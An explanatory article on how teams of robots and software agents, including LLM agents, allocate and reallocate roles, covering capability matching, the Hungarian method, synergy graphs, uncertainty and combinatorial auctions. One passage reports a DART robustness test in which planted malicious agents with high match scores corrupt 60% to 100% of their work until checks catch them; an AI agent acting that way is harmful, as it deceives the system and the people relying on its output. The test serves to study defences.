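# How teams of agents assign and reassign roles: capability matching, auctions, constraint optimisation and coalition formation

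## Roles, tasks and kinds of uncertainty

Role allocation is the problem of deciding which member of a team does what. It comes up wherever several software agents or robots work toward one goal, such as fire engines and ambulances in a disaster simulation, robot footballers, delivery drones, or language models that write and test a program together. The team needs a good assignment before work starts, and must change it in time when an agent fails, a new job turns up or the first assignment turns out badly. Operations researchers had an efficient method for the simplest version, matching workers with jobs, by 1955. Robotics researchers took up the problem in earnest in the 1990s, and interest has since revived with teams of language-model agents.

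### Agents, roles and tasks

An agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions. In an LLM agent, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses the actions, usually with a memory and a set of tools attached. A team is a group of agents with a common goal. *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (Nair and Tambe, 2011) defines this goal precisely for teams of simulated helicopters and fire engines, whose members share a single team reward equally and have no private rewards.

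Suppose a restaurant owner has three staff on a Saturday evening and needs a cook, a waiter and a dishwasher. These are roles, sets of responsibilities that one person takes on for the evening. A task is a single piece of work. Taking an order is a task for one person, while carrying a full keg up from the cellar needs two. At five o'clock the owner decides who takes which role, which is called allocation. At eight the cook burns a hand, so the waiter takes over the stove and the dishwasher starts carrying plates. This is reallocation, and it is usually harder than the first allocation because food is already in the oven and not everyone knows about the injury.

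*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM agent teams, distinguishes tasks, which are units of work, from roles, which are the functional positions from which agents carry them out. Other writers often use the two terms loosely. Role allocation is then a function that gives each agent a role. In a static allocation, the designer fixes that function beforehand, typically by prompting one model to plan and another to test. In a dynamic allocation, the agents pick roles, recruit teammates or create new ones while they work.

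Nair and Tambe separate role-taking actions from role-execution actions. This matters for reallocation because taking on a role is an action that can fail, and the role an agent holds limits what it can do next. In their helicopter missions, a transport can become a scout, but not the reverse.

Assignment can also fail because of ordinary bugs. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies the problems that practitioners reported with such systems and attributes 3.8% of them to roles. Of these 36 cases, 30 were errors in assignment and six were wrong role labels in logs and chat histories. In one of the assignment errors, the assignment step received too few compatibility scores and the whole process stopped. The small share may understate how often assignment goes wrong, because people would seldom file a bug report about a poor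 allocation that doesn't cause a crash.

### What an assignment is worth

To compare assignments, a team needs to score each one. *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) defines utility in a way that much of robotics has used since. For each robot and task, Q is the estimated quality of the result and C is the estimated cost of getting it, on the same scale. The utility is Q − C if the robot can do the task and Q exceeds C, and zero otherwise. A robot that does a job with quality 20 at cost 10 therefore has the same utility as one that does it with quality 15 at cost 5. In the simplest problems, the utility of a whole allocation is the sum of the utilities of its robot-task pairs.

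These estimates are inexact because sensors are noisy and the world changes. Gerkey and Matarić accept this and define an "optimal" allocation as the best one that anybody could construct from the information in the system, errors included. This is sensible, but it leaves most of the work of handling uncertainty to whoever supplies the estimates. Gerkey and Matarić also warn that leaving anything relevant to the team's performance out of the utility estimate can be detrimental, "if not catastrophic".

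### Easy and hard cases

Gerkey and Matarić sort allocation problems by three properties. An agent may handle one task at a time or several at once. A task may need one agent or several. The team may assign tasks only for the present, or may have enough information to plan a schedule. The eight combinations correspond to problems that operations researchers already knew.

| Agents handle | Tasks need | Assignment | Equivalent problem | Difficulty |
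|---|---|---|---|---|
| one task | one agent | now | optimal assignment | easy |
| one task | one agent | over time | scheduling on parallel machines | NP-hard |
| one task | several agents | now | set partitioning | NP-hard |
| one task | several agents | over time | coalition formation plus scheduling | NP-hard |
| several tasks | one agent | now | set partitioning, agents and tasks swapped | NP-hard |
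| several tasks | one agent | over time | coalition formation plus scheduling, swapped | NP-hard |
| several tasks | several agents | now | set covering | NP-hard |
| several tasks | several agents | over time | scheduling with shared tasks and multipurpose machines | NP-hard |

Only one row of the table is "easy", meaning that an exact method can solve the problem in time that grows polynomially with its size. Nobody has such a method for an NP-hard problem, and finding one would also give a fast method for a large class of other problems.

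The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one-to-one assignment of m robots to n tasks in time proportional to mn². Gerkey and Matarić ran it on a 700 MHz Pentium III, an ordinary processor of the time, and solved problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second. Many robot teams nevertheless used a greedy rule, which repeatedly picks the robot-task pair with the highest utility from those still available. Suppose Ana is worth 10 as a cook and 9 as a waiter, while Ben is worth 9 as a cook and nothing as a waiter. The greedy rule makes Ana the cook and Ben the waiter, for a total of 10, while swapping them gives 18. The greedy total is always at least half the optimum, which would be 9 in this example.

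In this easy case, reallocation means solving the same problem with new numbers. Robot football teams recompute their roles about ten times a second. The project page *Multi-Robot Task Allocation* explains that a method with no overhead can keep the assignment optimal all the time, while one with so much overhead that it runs only once gives an assignment that gets worse as conditions change. Constant switching has drawbacks too, so some football teams restrict it. Forbidding it altogether also reduces performance. If tasks arrive one at a time and an agent must keep the first task it gets, the greedy rule guarantees only a third of what a planner who knew all the tasks in advance would have achieved, and no other rule can guarantee more without a model of the tasks still to come.

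Assignment becomes much harder when tasks need several agents, because a group's value may differ from the sum of its members' values. A group that lacks a tool the task requires is worth nothing for that task, however capable its members are. The planner may therefore have to value every possible group, of which there are 63 with six agents and more than a million with twenty. Planning over time multiplies the options. For example, a depot that sends out packages of different sizes must decide which robots carry each package together and in what order the packages go.

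Airlines have long faced set partitioning problems when they schedule crews. These problems are NP-hard, but by the mid-1990s approximate methods handled instances with hundreds of rows or columns in tens of seconds at most. Gerkey and Matarić thought such methods could work for small and medium robot teams, particularly where distance or differences in equipment rule out most groups in advance.

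### Tasks that depend on each other

All of this assumes that the tasks are independent, which Gerkey and Matarić themselves call a strong assumption. It fails when robots explore a building, because the distance a robot must travel to room C depends on whether it has just come from room A or room B. Even for one robot, finding the shortest route through the rooms is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard.

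Korsah, Stentz and Dias (2013), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, argued that such interdependence had become too common in realistic problems to be left out, as it was in the older scheme. Their taxonomy, iTax, keeps the three properties and adds a fourth, the kind of dependence, which Aziz, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots*, summarise as four levels. With no dependencies, an agent's utility for a task is unaffected by its other tasks or by other agents. With in-schedule dependencies, it varies with the agent's other tasks, as in the exploration example. With cross-schedule dependencies, it varies with what other agents do, for instance when one robot must clear a road before another can use it. Complex dependencies arise when a job can be divided in more than one way and the best way depends on who is available, so dividing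 the work and assigning it become a single problem. For example, a restaurant can serve a wedding party at the table or from a buffet, and should choose the buffet if it is short of waiters.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2025) focuses on cross-schedule dependencies. In its disaster scenario, some robots search for survivors and others clear debris. A clearing job near a search site is worth more than the same job elsewhere, because the clearing robot will be close by if the searcher gets stuck. The value of one robot's task therefore depends on the routes of all the others, and the performance guarantees of standard auction methods no longer hold.

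### Six helicopters

A small example shows how much a planner can lose by ignoring uncertainty. Six helicopters must carry cargo over hostile ground. Some scout ahead to clear the route, and the rest wait as transports. Each scout survives independently with probability 0.5, and the transports arrive only if at least one scout survives. This simplifies the mission in Nair and Tambe, which has three routes and so 84 ways to divide six helicopters among three scouting parties and a transport party.

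With k scouts the chance of losing all of them is 0.5^k, so the expected number of transports that arrive is

(6 − k) × (1 − 0.5^k).

| Scouts | Transports | Chance that a scout survives | Expected arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.875 | 2.625 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.9375 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.969 |

The best choice is two scouts. A planner that ignores failure uses only the second column, where the values for one, two and three scouts are 5, 4 and 3, so it picks one scout. It forecasts five arrivals, but the average is 2.5 because half the time none arrive. Adding the second scout leaves one fewer transport but raises the expected number of arrivals by a fifth.

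A rough estimate of the survival probability, p, is enough. Two scouts beat one when 4 × (1 − (1 − p)²) > 5p, which means p < 0.75, and they beat three when p is above about 0.23. Any estimate between those limits gives the same allocation. The plan goes wrong if the planner sets p to 1 without noticing, because one scout then appears better than two.

The best assignment also depends on the choice of utility. If utility is the expected number of arrivals, an even chance of five transports arriving is worth the same as a certainty of two and a half. If the mission were to deliver one vital load that any single transport could carry, five scouts would be best. The example is also simpler than most missions because no transport can replace a lost scout.

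### Five kinds of uncertainty

The helicopter calculations include only outcome uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether an action will succeed or an agent will survive it. The planner knows the exact probabilities but cannot tell which scouts will survive.

Capability uncertainty is not knowing how well an agent will perform a role. If nobody knows whether this type of helicopter survives three times in ten or seven times in ten, the planner is uncertain about the survival probability p. Experience can reduce that uncertainty, but the outcome of each flight is uncertain even when p is known exactly. This problem arises with LLM agents because models and tools that nominally do the same thing differ in how well they do it. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) auctions the steps of a reasoning problem to expert models and tools, and awards each step based on calibrated competence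 rather than the bidder's raw confidence.

Observation uncertainty is not knowing whether teammates will learn what has happened. Nair and Tambe's transports may miss the loss of a scout, so nobody replaces it, or miss the signal that the route is clear, so they never leave. This can change the best allocation even when the odds of survival stay the same. Suppose each surviving scout's signal independently has a 0.4 chance of getting through, and the transports wait until they receive one. Each scout then survives and gets its signal through with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Two scouts give 1.44 expected arrivals and three give 1.464, so it is now slightly better to use a third agent as a scout than as a transport.

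These kinds of uncertainty occur together in the field. *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (2026) deals with robots whose surroundings affect how fast they travel and work, how well they communicate, and what they can observe of each other and their tasks. A robot that stops communicating may have failed, be slow, or be working normally behind a wall, and each case calls for a different reallocation.

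Task uncertainty is not knowing which tasks exist now or will appear later. The restaurant does not know how many guests will walk in. Rossano and colleagues give each search site a probability that it will need debris clearing and an expected delay before anyone finds out. Their method keeps the debris-clearing robots busy near sites that might need them, instead of sending them to those sites in advance. In simulated missions with deadlines, this raised the expected mission value by up to 15% over methods that assign spare robots as insurance.

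Commitment uncertainty is not knowing the other agents' private costs and prior commitments. For example, the waiter may have promised a babysitter to be home by ten. Gerkey and Matarić's easy case doesn't need this category because it assumes the assignment method can collect the robots' utility estimates. That assumption is reasonable when one owner runs the whole fleet, but much less so when the agents belong to different firms. Better sensors don't reduce this uncertainty, because the agent that has the information must choose to reveal it and may benefit from withholding or exaggerating it.

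## Matching agents to roles by capability

The most direct way to fill a role is to compare what it requires with what each agent can do. Early systems compared lists of skills. Later ones used scores and probability distributions, and some 2026 systems compare vectors computed from written descriptions.

### Lists of required skills

In a symbolic match, a developer lists the capabilities that each role requires and those that each agent has. An agent qualifies for a role if it has every capability on the role's list. In the helicopter mission, scouts and transports might both need to fly, but a scout might also need a radar and a transport a cargo hold. A helicopter with a radar but no cargo hold qualifies only as a scout.

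Guided team selection, a method from the mid-1990s, applies this idea to whole teams. When a goal comes up, agents often choose a team from scratch by exchanging messages about their abilities and workloads, which can take too long in an emergency. With guided selection, developers write recipes beforehand that specify the abilities a team needs and the conditions that must hold when it forms, for example that no member is already busy. The agents then look for members who fit the recipe instead of working out what kind of team they need.

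Tambe, Pynadath and Chauvat (2000), in *Building dynamic agent organizations in cyberspace*, built teams from agents that different developers had written. The programmer writes an abstract "team-oriented program" that sets out the team's organisation and tasks, and a software wrapper around each agent handles coordination. They applied this approach to a simulated evacuation of civilians from hostile territory. A skill list covers the capabilities of the agents and people in such teams, but they also differ in their preferences and in how much autonomy they will grant (Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues, *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*).

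If three helicopters have a radar, all three qualify as scouts, and the capability list gives no reason to prefer the one that finds twice as many targets. The software must pick the first one it finds, choose at random or use another rule, such as picking the least busy. If no agent qualifies, the list doesn't distinguish an agent that lacks one of the five required skills from one that lacks all five. The fit is therefore qualitative, showing only whether an agent can do the job at all. That is often enough for finding an emergency substitute, as the teamwork software STEAM does when a member fails.

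Even yes-or-no matching can leave a role unfilled if the software assigns one role at a time. Suppose one helicopter has a radar and a cargo hold, and another has only a radar. If the first becomes the scout, the second can't serve as the transport.

### Scores and the best assignment

Scores allow a finer comparison. Suppose two agents have these utilities:

| Agent | Scout | Transport |
|---|---|---|
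| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 1 |

The greedy rule makes A the scout and B the transport, for a total of 10. The optimal assignment makes B the scout and A the transport, for a total of 16. A is better than B at both jobs, but moving from scout to transport lowers A's score by only 1 point and B's by 7.

The Hungarian method finds this assignment by turning scores into losses. Subtracting each score from the highest one, 9, gives losses of 0 and 1 for A and 1 and 8 for B. The method then subtracts the smallest loss in each row from that row, which leaves 0 and 1 for A and 0 and 7 for B. It does the same with each column, which takes 1 off the transport column and leaves 0 and 0 for A and 0 and 6 for B. Each subtraction changes the total of every complete assignment by the same amount, so the best assignment stays the same. An assignment that uses only zeros must be optimal, and the only one here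 has B as scout and A as transport. In larger tables, these subtractions may not produce enough zeros, and the method then makes further adjustments until there are enough.

The scores don't have to be exact. With the other three scores unchanged, A should be the transport as long as B's true transport score is below 7, so the estimate of 1 could be badly wrong without affecting the decision.

A role that needs two agents can have two identical columns in the table. This works if the second agent adds as much as the first, but in the helicopter mission the second scout adds less.

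### Greedy assignment in robot football

*On Role Allocation in RoboCup* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) examined how teams assigned roles in RoboCup, an international robot football competition. Players typically scored themselves for each role with a weighted sum of factors such as their distance from the ball and from the position the role required. Most teams then used some form of the greedy rule, although exact methods were fast enough.

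The team ART99 ranked the roles by priority and gave each in turn to the best player still free. Gerkey and Matarić class this method as greedy and conclude that it achieves at least half the optimal total. That holds only if the more important roles carry much larger weights in the total. Suppose the total is a plain sum, and player A scores 1 in the first role and 100 in the second, while player B scores 0 in both. The priority rule puts A in the first role for a total of 1, although swapping the players would give 100.

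CS Freiburg let two players swap roles only if both would score higher in their new roles. In the example above, this rule would leave A as scout and B as transport, for a total of 10. Swapping would raise the total to 16, but A would refuse because its own score would drop from 9 to 8. The "stable marriage" procedure, in which players propose to roles and each role keeps its best proposer, can also miss the highest total, although Gerkey and Matarić describe it as a distributed way of reaching that total. In the same example, both agents propose to the scout role, which keeps A, so B becomes transport. This outcome is stable because A and the scout role are each other's first choice, but the total is again 10.

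A team can find the optimal assignment more simply by having each player broadcast its scores for all the roles in one message. Every player then runs the Hungarian method on the same table of scores.

Gerkey and Matarić leave open whether optimal assignment would win more matches. In small problems the greedy rule often finds the best assignment or one close to it. CS Freiburg won its league at RoboCup 2000 with its imperfect swapping rule, which suggests that optimal assignment was not essential. This is weak evidence, since a team can also win through better ball control or faster robots.

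When roles are reassigned frequently and two players have almost equal scores, small changes in the estimates can make them swap roles repeatedly and spend the match running between positions. Gerkey and Matarić attribute this to the scores leaving out what it takes to change roles. The team RMIT United added a fixed bonus to each player's score for its current role, so that a player switched only for a clear gain.

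### Capability that depends on teammates

A table of scores also treats the roles as independent, which Gerkey and Matarić concede is "rarely, if ever, true" of robot teams.

Genter, Agmon and Stone (2013), in *Role-Based Ad Hoc Teamwork*, study an agent that joins a team whose members it can't control. The agent should choose the role with the highest marginal utility, which is the team's score with the newcomer in that role minus its score without the newcomer. This may not be the role the agent is best at. Suppose A scores 9 as a scout and 8 as a transport, and B, who scores 8 as a scout, is already scouting. If only the best scout counts, A adds 9 − 8 = 1 as a second scout and 8 as a transport, so it should be a transport. If the scouts' scores add up, A adds 9 as a scout and should scout. The agent therefore needs to know how the team's result depends on the mix of roles, as well as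 its own ability. Genter and colleagues assume that it knows exactly which roles its teammates are playing, but in practice it would have to infer them by watching.

Some agents also work better with particular partners. In 2010, Somchaya Liemhetcharat and Manuela Veloso introduced the mutual state capability-based role assignment model (MuSCRA), which gives capabilities to pairs of agents. They extended the idea to larger groups with the synergy graph. *Modeling and Learning Synergy for Team Formation with Heterogeneous Agents* (Liemhetcharat and Veloso, 2012) defines this graph as a network in which each point is an agent whose performance follows a normal distribution. Agents that work well together are separated by few steps. The value of a pair is the sum of the two agents' performances, multiplied by a weight that falls with distance, for example one divided by the number of steps.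 The value of a team is the average over all its pairs.

In the paper's worked example, two agents with means of 5 are one step apart, so the pair is worth 10. Adding a third agent with a mean of 23, four steps from both, creates two pairs worth (5 + 23)/4 = 7 each and lowers the average across pairs to 8. Adding instead an agent with a mean of 20, one step from both, creates two pairs worth 25 each and raises the average to 20, so this agent is the better recruit despite its lower mean.

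The average is an odd measure for comparing teams of different sizes. Three equally good agents, all one step apart, have the same value as two of them, even on a job where a third agent would help. Liemhetcharat and Veloso mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the team size is known in advance.

One method ranks teams by the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, where the multiple depends on a risk setting between 0 and 1. For example, a steady team has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, while an erratic team has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. At a risk setting of 0.75, the multiple is about 0.67, and the erratic team ranks higher, with a score of 11.0 to the steady team's 10.7. At 0.25, the multiple is about −0.67, and the steady team ranks higher, with 9.3 to 7.0.

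A program can learn the graph from observed results, so nobody has to draw it by hand. It starts with a random graph and uses the results to estimate the agents' abilities. It then adds or removes links, mostly keeping changes that make the observed results more likely. In simulations, Liemhetcharat and Veloso gave the program 100 results for every pair and every triple of agents. With ten agents and a single sub-task, the five-member teams chosen from the learned graph averaged 99.95 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible team) to 100 (the best). With five sub-tasks, the average fell to 89.65 and the standard deviation was 30 points, so some of the chosen teams must have been very poor.

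These tests drew their data from a hidden synergy graph, which favours the method. In a harder test, each robot could perform certain actions with certain probabilities of success, and the data no longer followed the model's assumptions. Synergy graphs still scored between 93 and 97, while ASyMTRe, an established program for forming robot teams, scored between 59 and 64 even though it was given the true probabilities. Part of the gap arose because ASyMTRe plans for a set number of outputs, while the test rewarded as much output as possible. The synergy method also needed 16,500 trials for ten agents, with 100 for each of the 45 pairs and 120 triples. That many trials is practical in simulation but would take a very long time with real robots.

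Synergy graphs select team members but don't assign them roles. To assign roles, Liemhetcharat and Veloso (2012), in *Weighted synergy graphs for role assignment in ad hoc heterogeneous robot teams*, gave each agent a separate capability for each role. According to Genter and colleagues, the resulting assignments outperformed those of other algorithms in simulated disaster rescue and in foraging with real robots.

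### Uncertain and learned capabilities

A planner that can only estimate agents' capabilities can assign more capability than a task needs. *Robust Task Scheduling for Heterogeneous Robot Teams under Capability Uncertainty* (Fu, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes each agent by a list of random quantities, such as how much ground it can search per second and how many people it can carry. Some of these quantities add up across a team, like seats. Others are limited by the weakest member, so a team can fly only if all its members can. Each task has minimum levels for the team's combined capabilities, and there may be alternative combinations that meet its requirements.

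The planner minimises a combination of travel energy, time and risk. It measures risk by the conditional value at risk, which is the average shortfall in the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. Suppose a rescue needs 10 seats. One team always has 11, while another has 16 nine times out of ten and 5 otherwise. The second team has more seats on average (14.9), but it is 5 short in its worst tenth of cases, while the first always has enough. Penalising variance, as some earlier methods do, can also mislead, because a team that has either 20 or 30 seats has high variance but always has enough.

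Fu and colleagues solved test cases with up to 140 agents and 40 tasks. Before the mission, their planner decides how to divide each task, who does it and when, and the plan then stays fixed. The team therefore has to rely on spare capability instead of reallocation. This protects the team if robots turn out somewhat weaker than expected, but not if a robot breaks down completely and the margin is too small to cover the loss.

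Someone still has to supply numbers for agents' capabilities and tasks' requirements. *Learning Task Requirements and Agent Capabilities for Multi-agent Task Allocation* (Fu, Smith and colleagues, 2022) estimates them from the results of whole teams. It assumes that a team's capabilities are the sum of its members', and that people know which skills each type of agent has and each task needs, but not how much of each. The program then looks for the highest requirements that every successful team would have met.

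For example, suppose that three teams can each lift a crate: two large robots, one large and two small robots, and four small robots. Only the ratio between capabilities matters, so the program makes the lifting capabilities of the two types sum to 1. The highest requirement that fits all three successes is 4/3, with a capability of 2/3 for a large robot and 1/3 for a small one. A large robot therefore has twice the lifting capability of a small one, a result the program reaches without testing any robot alone. With 40 tasks and six types of agent, learning took about 12 seconds, and the prediction errors were between 0.5% and 2%.

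The fit uses only the successes, so its quality depends on which teams people tried. If every successful team was larger than necessary, the learned requirement will be too high and later missions will use more robots than they need. The fit also assumes that capabilities add up, so it can't capture the effects that synergy graphs describe, such as two good robots getting in each other's way.

### Matching descriptions of language-model agents

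Open systems of LLM agents may have thousands of candidates and no table of scores, but each agent has a written profile. *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform designed for millions of agents, which publish their identity and capabilities on standard "Agent Cards". To fill a job, the platform turns the job description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It compares this with the embeddings of the agents' profiles by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and keeps the best matches above a threshold. Agents can also volunteer. A ranking model then chooses among all the candidates by relevance, past performance, price and the user's constraints.

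*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) is a smaller system with readable vectors, which rate agents and tasks on ten skills, including spatial reasoning, path planning and splitting a task into steps. An agent's suitability for a task is the cosine similarity between their vectors, plus a bonus for the agent's reputation and minus a penalty for its current workload.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, which matters for skill ratings. Suppose a task needs only navigation. An agent rated 0.2 for navigation and 0 for planning scores 1, a perfect match, because its vector points in the same direction as the task's. An agent rated 0.9 for both scores 0.71, although it is far better at navigation, because the measure rewards specialisation.

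Written profiles can also be inaccurate. In Holos, a language model writes the profiles of the platform's own agents before they have done any work. A hashing scheme then assigns each agent a model, ranging from lightweight to the most capable. Two agents with nearly identical profiles could therefore differ greatly in ability. The profile is still somewhat informative, because the platform also uses it to choose the agent's tools. But a new agent starts with a standard credit score, so its past performance can't correct a misleading profile until it has completed some jobs.

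The DART experiments come closest to measuring how much a capability profile helps. Kumal and colleagues ran 19 agents on 150 tasks five times. Assignment by capability match alone succeeded on 89.07% of tasks. Adding reputation raised this to 90.40%, but results varied by about two points between runs, so the difference could be chance. The full system, which also accounts for workload, provides incentives and monitors for anomalies, reached 93.33%.

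The 89% is weak evidence of how well matching works, because DART draws agents at random with only a mild preference for suitable ones. Under the published formula, the most suitable agent is at most 2.7 times as likely to get a task as the least suitable. A perfectly suited agent among 18 completely unsuitable ones would get about 13% of the tasks.

In another test, Kumal and colleagues added three malicious agents with high match scores (0.89 to 0.93). From round 30, one agent corrupted 60% of its work, another 70% and the third all of it. Checks on the finished work caught the agent that always cheated within two rounds, but took 11 and 20 rounds to catch the other two. The system's success rate was 87.6% between rounds 30 and 64 and recovered to 99.8% afterwards. The researchers had deliberately set the malicious agents' match scores high, so the scores could not have revealed the cheating.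 The test shows that an agent with a good profile can still be malicious, but not how often ordinary agents' profiles are wrong. Measuring that would require comparing each agent's stated skills with its results on tasks that need them.

### Which uncertainties matching covers

Matching deals mainly with capability uncertainty, but the distributions in these models often mix it with outcome uncertainty. In a synergy graph, the spread is how much an agent's performance varies between attempts. The graph doesn't record how reliable the estimates are, so an average from three trials counts as much as one from a hundred. The robust scheduling of Fu and colleagues allows for both estimation error and real variation, but combines them in a single distribution. This is enough to set a safety margin but doesn't help a team decide whether to test a robot first, because testing would reduce only the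 estimation error.

Observation uncertainty can cause errors when agents compute the assignment separately. If a robot footballer misses a message, it may compute a different assignment from its teammates, and two players may take the same role. Gerkey and Matarić consider this harmless because the players recompute the assignment so often. In a delivery team that assigns its drones once an hour, the mistake would last much longer.

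None of these methods predicts which tasks will appear. A team can run the match again when a new task arrives, but by then the only suitable agent may be busy with something less important.

Comparing capabilities helps less with commitment uncertainty, because a capable agent may have other plans. DART's workload penalty covers only work that DART itself assigned. Holos also lets agents decide whether to bid for a job and at what price, so they can account for costs and commitments that aren't visible to the platform.

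## Combinatorial auctions for sets of roles

Bidding lets agents account for their private costs, but pricing each role separately is hard because an agent's cost for one role often depends on whether it also gets another. In a combinatorial auction, agents bid on sets of roles, and the auctioneer looks for the combination of bids that fills every role at the lowest total price.

### Why bids on single roles fail

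Suppose a team needs a welder and a digger to lay a pipeline. Agent A would spend 20 on travelling to the site, 20 on welding and 20 on digging, so either role alone would cost it 40 and both together would cost 60. The auctioneer takes a separate bid for each role. If A asks 40 for digging, it loses to a rival who asks 30, even though digging would cost A only 20 more if it were already there to weld. If A asks 20 for digging, expecting to win the welding too, it may win only the digging and lose 20.

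Sandholm (2002), in *Algorithm for optimal winner determination in combinatorial auctions*, points out that if the roles are auctioned one after another, a bidder must still estimate what it will win in later rounds. That depends on its rivals' bids, which depend on the rivals' own guesses. A avoids this guesswork by asking 60 for the pair.

An agent may also charge more for two roles together than for the same roles separately. Agent E could either weld or dig in a free afternoon, for 40 each, but doing both would mean cancelling another job, so it asks 120 for the pair. An auctioneer who may accept any bids that don't overlap will accept E's two single bids, for a total of 80, instead of the bid for the pair. Sandholm solves this by letting bidders link their bids with an "exclusive or", so the auctioneer may accept at most one of them.

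### From a recipe to a set of bids

*A Combinatorial Auction for Collaborative Planning* (Hunsberger and Grosz, 2000) presents an auction for agents that already have other work. The group receives a request to do a job within a set period for a set payment, and should accept if the agents can find a way to do it for less.

The group starts with one or more recipes for the job, each listing the subtasks and their required order. The example recipe for laying a pipeline has seven subtasks and requires welding the pipe before filling the ditch. A recipe can also set delays, such as at least 20 minutes between laying the pipe and loading the junk.

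The recipe then assigns each subtask to exactly one role. The welder prepares and welds the pipe, the digger digs and fills the ditch, and the loader lays the pipe and loads the junk. Every pipeline job has these three roles, and this recipe adds a fourth, the grass planter. Agents therefore bid on four roles instead of seven subtasks. An agent that can't do one of a role's subtasks can rule out that role without working out the cost of its other subtasks.

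A bid names a set of roles, a price and any time limits. In one sample bid, an agent offers to be both welder and grass planter for $300, provided the whole job takes place between 3:30 and 7:30 p.m. and the pipe preparation happens before 4:00. The agent doesn't have to reveal its schedule for the rest of the day.

Each recipe has its own auction, because a role may involve different subtasks under different recipes. An agent might bid low for the welder role under one recipe and be unable to fill it under another. For each recipe, the auctioneer finds the acceptable combination of bids with the lowest total, and then chooses the recipe whose total is lowest.

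Hunsberger and Grosz's rules allow one agent to win several bids and don't include exclusive-or bids, so agent E could still win both roles. Time limits may not prevent this, because E's two bids could rely on the same free hour.

### Finding the winning bids

Winner determination is the search for the best compatible combination. In this auction, the combination must fill every role exactly once, and there must be a schedule that satisfies both the recipe and the time limits in all the accepted bids. Suppose that a simpler recipe has three roles and the agents submit five bids:

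| Agent | Roles | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | welder | 40 |
| A | welder and digger | 60 |
| B | digger | 30 |
| C | loader and digger | 50 |
| D | loader | 35 |

Hunsberger and Grosz adapted a depth-first search by Sandholm. It builds one combination as far as it can, then backs up and tries the next alternative. At each step it adds a bid for the first role that is still empty. Taking the roles in the order welder, digger, loader, the search goes as follows:

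1. It starts with A's bid of 40 for welder and adds B as digger and D as loader. This fills every role for 105.
2. It backs up to A's first bid and tries C, who would fill both remaining roles. The total is 90, the best so far.
3. It backs up again and tries A's bid of 60 for welder and digger. Adding D brings the total to 95, which is more than 90, so the search drops this combination.

A and C win at 90. With only the single-role bids, the job would cost 105.

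The search drops a combination as soon as its cost exceeds that of the best complete one, even if some roles are still empty. It also tracks the earliest and latest possible time for every subtask and drops combinations whose times conflict. Suppose A's first bid requires the welding to happen after 2 p.m., and C's bid requires someone to fill the ditch before 1 p.m. The welding must happen before the ditch is filled, so the search rejects this pair of bids. The best combination is then A's second bid with D's, at a total cost of 95, provided that their times are compatible.

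A set of k bids has 2^k possible combinations, and *The Winner Determination Problem* (Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm) reports that listing them all is infeasible beyond about 30 bids. Winner determination is NP-complete even if all bids have the same price and none covers more than three items. If no bid covers more than two items, a matching algorithm solves the problem quickly, but allowing exclusive-or bids makes even that case NP-complete.

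In practice, sparse bids make the search much easier. With 100 items there are 2^100 − 1 possible sets, and bidders will name only a tiny fraction of them. Dynamic programming, a standard method, computes the best result for every possible set, even those without bids, which limits it to about 20 to 30 items. Sandholm's search combines only the bids that agents have submitted.

The number of items still strongly affects the size of the search. Sandholm's *Optimal Winner Determination Algorithms* gives an upper limit of (n/m)^m complete search paths for n bids on m items, if no items need placeholder bids. With five bids per item, the limit is 5^m, which is 15,625 for six roles and about 9.8 million for ten, but about 10^28 for 40 separate subtasks. Grouping subtasks into roles can therefore make an otherwise impractical search feasible.

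### Three experiments on the search

Hunsberger and Grosz tested their algorithm on random recipes and bids. They drew the price per subtask randomly between 10 and 20, so a bid on two roles had no built-in discount. The experiments therefore measure how the search behaves, not how much money teams save by bidding on sets of roles.

The first experiment varied the number of roles. Each recipe had 40 subtasks grouped into 6, 8 or 10 roles, and there were 50 bids, each for one or two roles and without time limits. Averaged over 40 runs, the search was much faster with fewer roles. It also found solutions close to the optimum fairly early and spent much of its time on small improvements. This makes it useful as an anytime algorithm, since a team can stop it early and still have a good assignment. Hunsberger and Grosz suggest that the agents could commit to such a solution and keep looking for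 a better one.

They expected much worse performance with 40 separate subtasks but didn't test it. With 50 bids on one or two subtasks each, about six of the 40 would typically have no bid, so a fair test would need many more bids. A matching algorithm can also solve the problem quickly when bids cover at most two roles and have no time limits. The running time in this experiment therefore increased because of the search method, not because the problems were inherently difficult.

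The second experiment measured how often the bids could fill every role. It used 40 subtasks in 10 roles, between 20 and 90 bids, and a varying density of time limits. A bid can set an earliest and a latest time for each subtask, and the density is the share of these possible limits that it includes. The sample bid for welder and grass planter covers three subtasks and includes one of six possible limits, so its density is 1/6. The chance of filling every role fell sharply as the density rose, and additional bids partly made up for this.

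The third experiment used 30 subtasks, 8 roles and 75 bids of one to three roles each. Hunsberger and Grosz chose these numbers so that at least 90% of runs had a solution at every density. As the density rose, the best solution became more expensive, but the search found it faster. Both effects occurred because time limits ruled out combinations, including some that would have been the cheapest, and left the search fewer to explore.

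These results suggest running the auction in rounds. Agents that can offer lower prices in return for stricter time limits could submit those bids first, because the auctioneer can check them quickly. If no combination of bids is cheap enough, agents can then add more flexible bids at higher prices.

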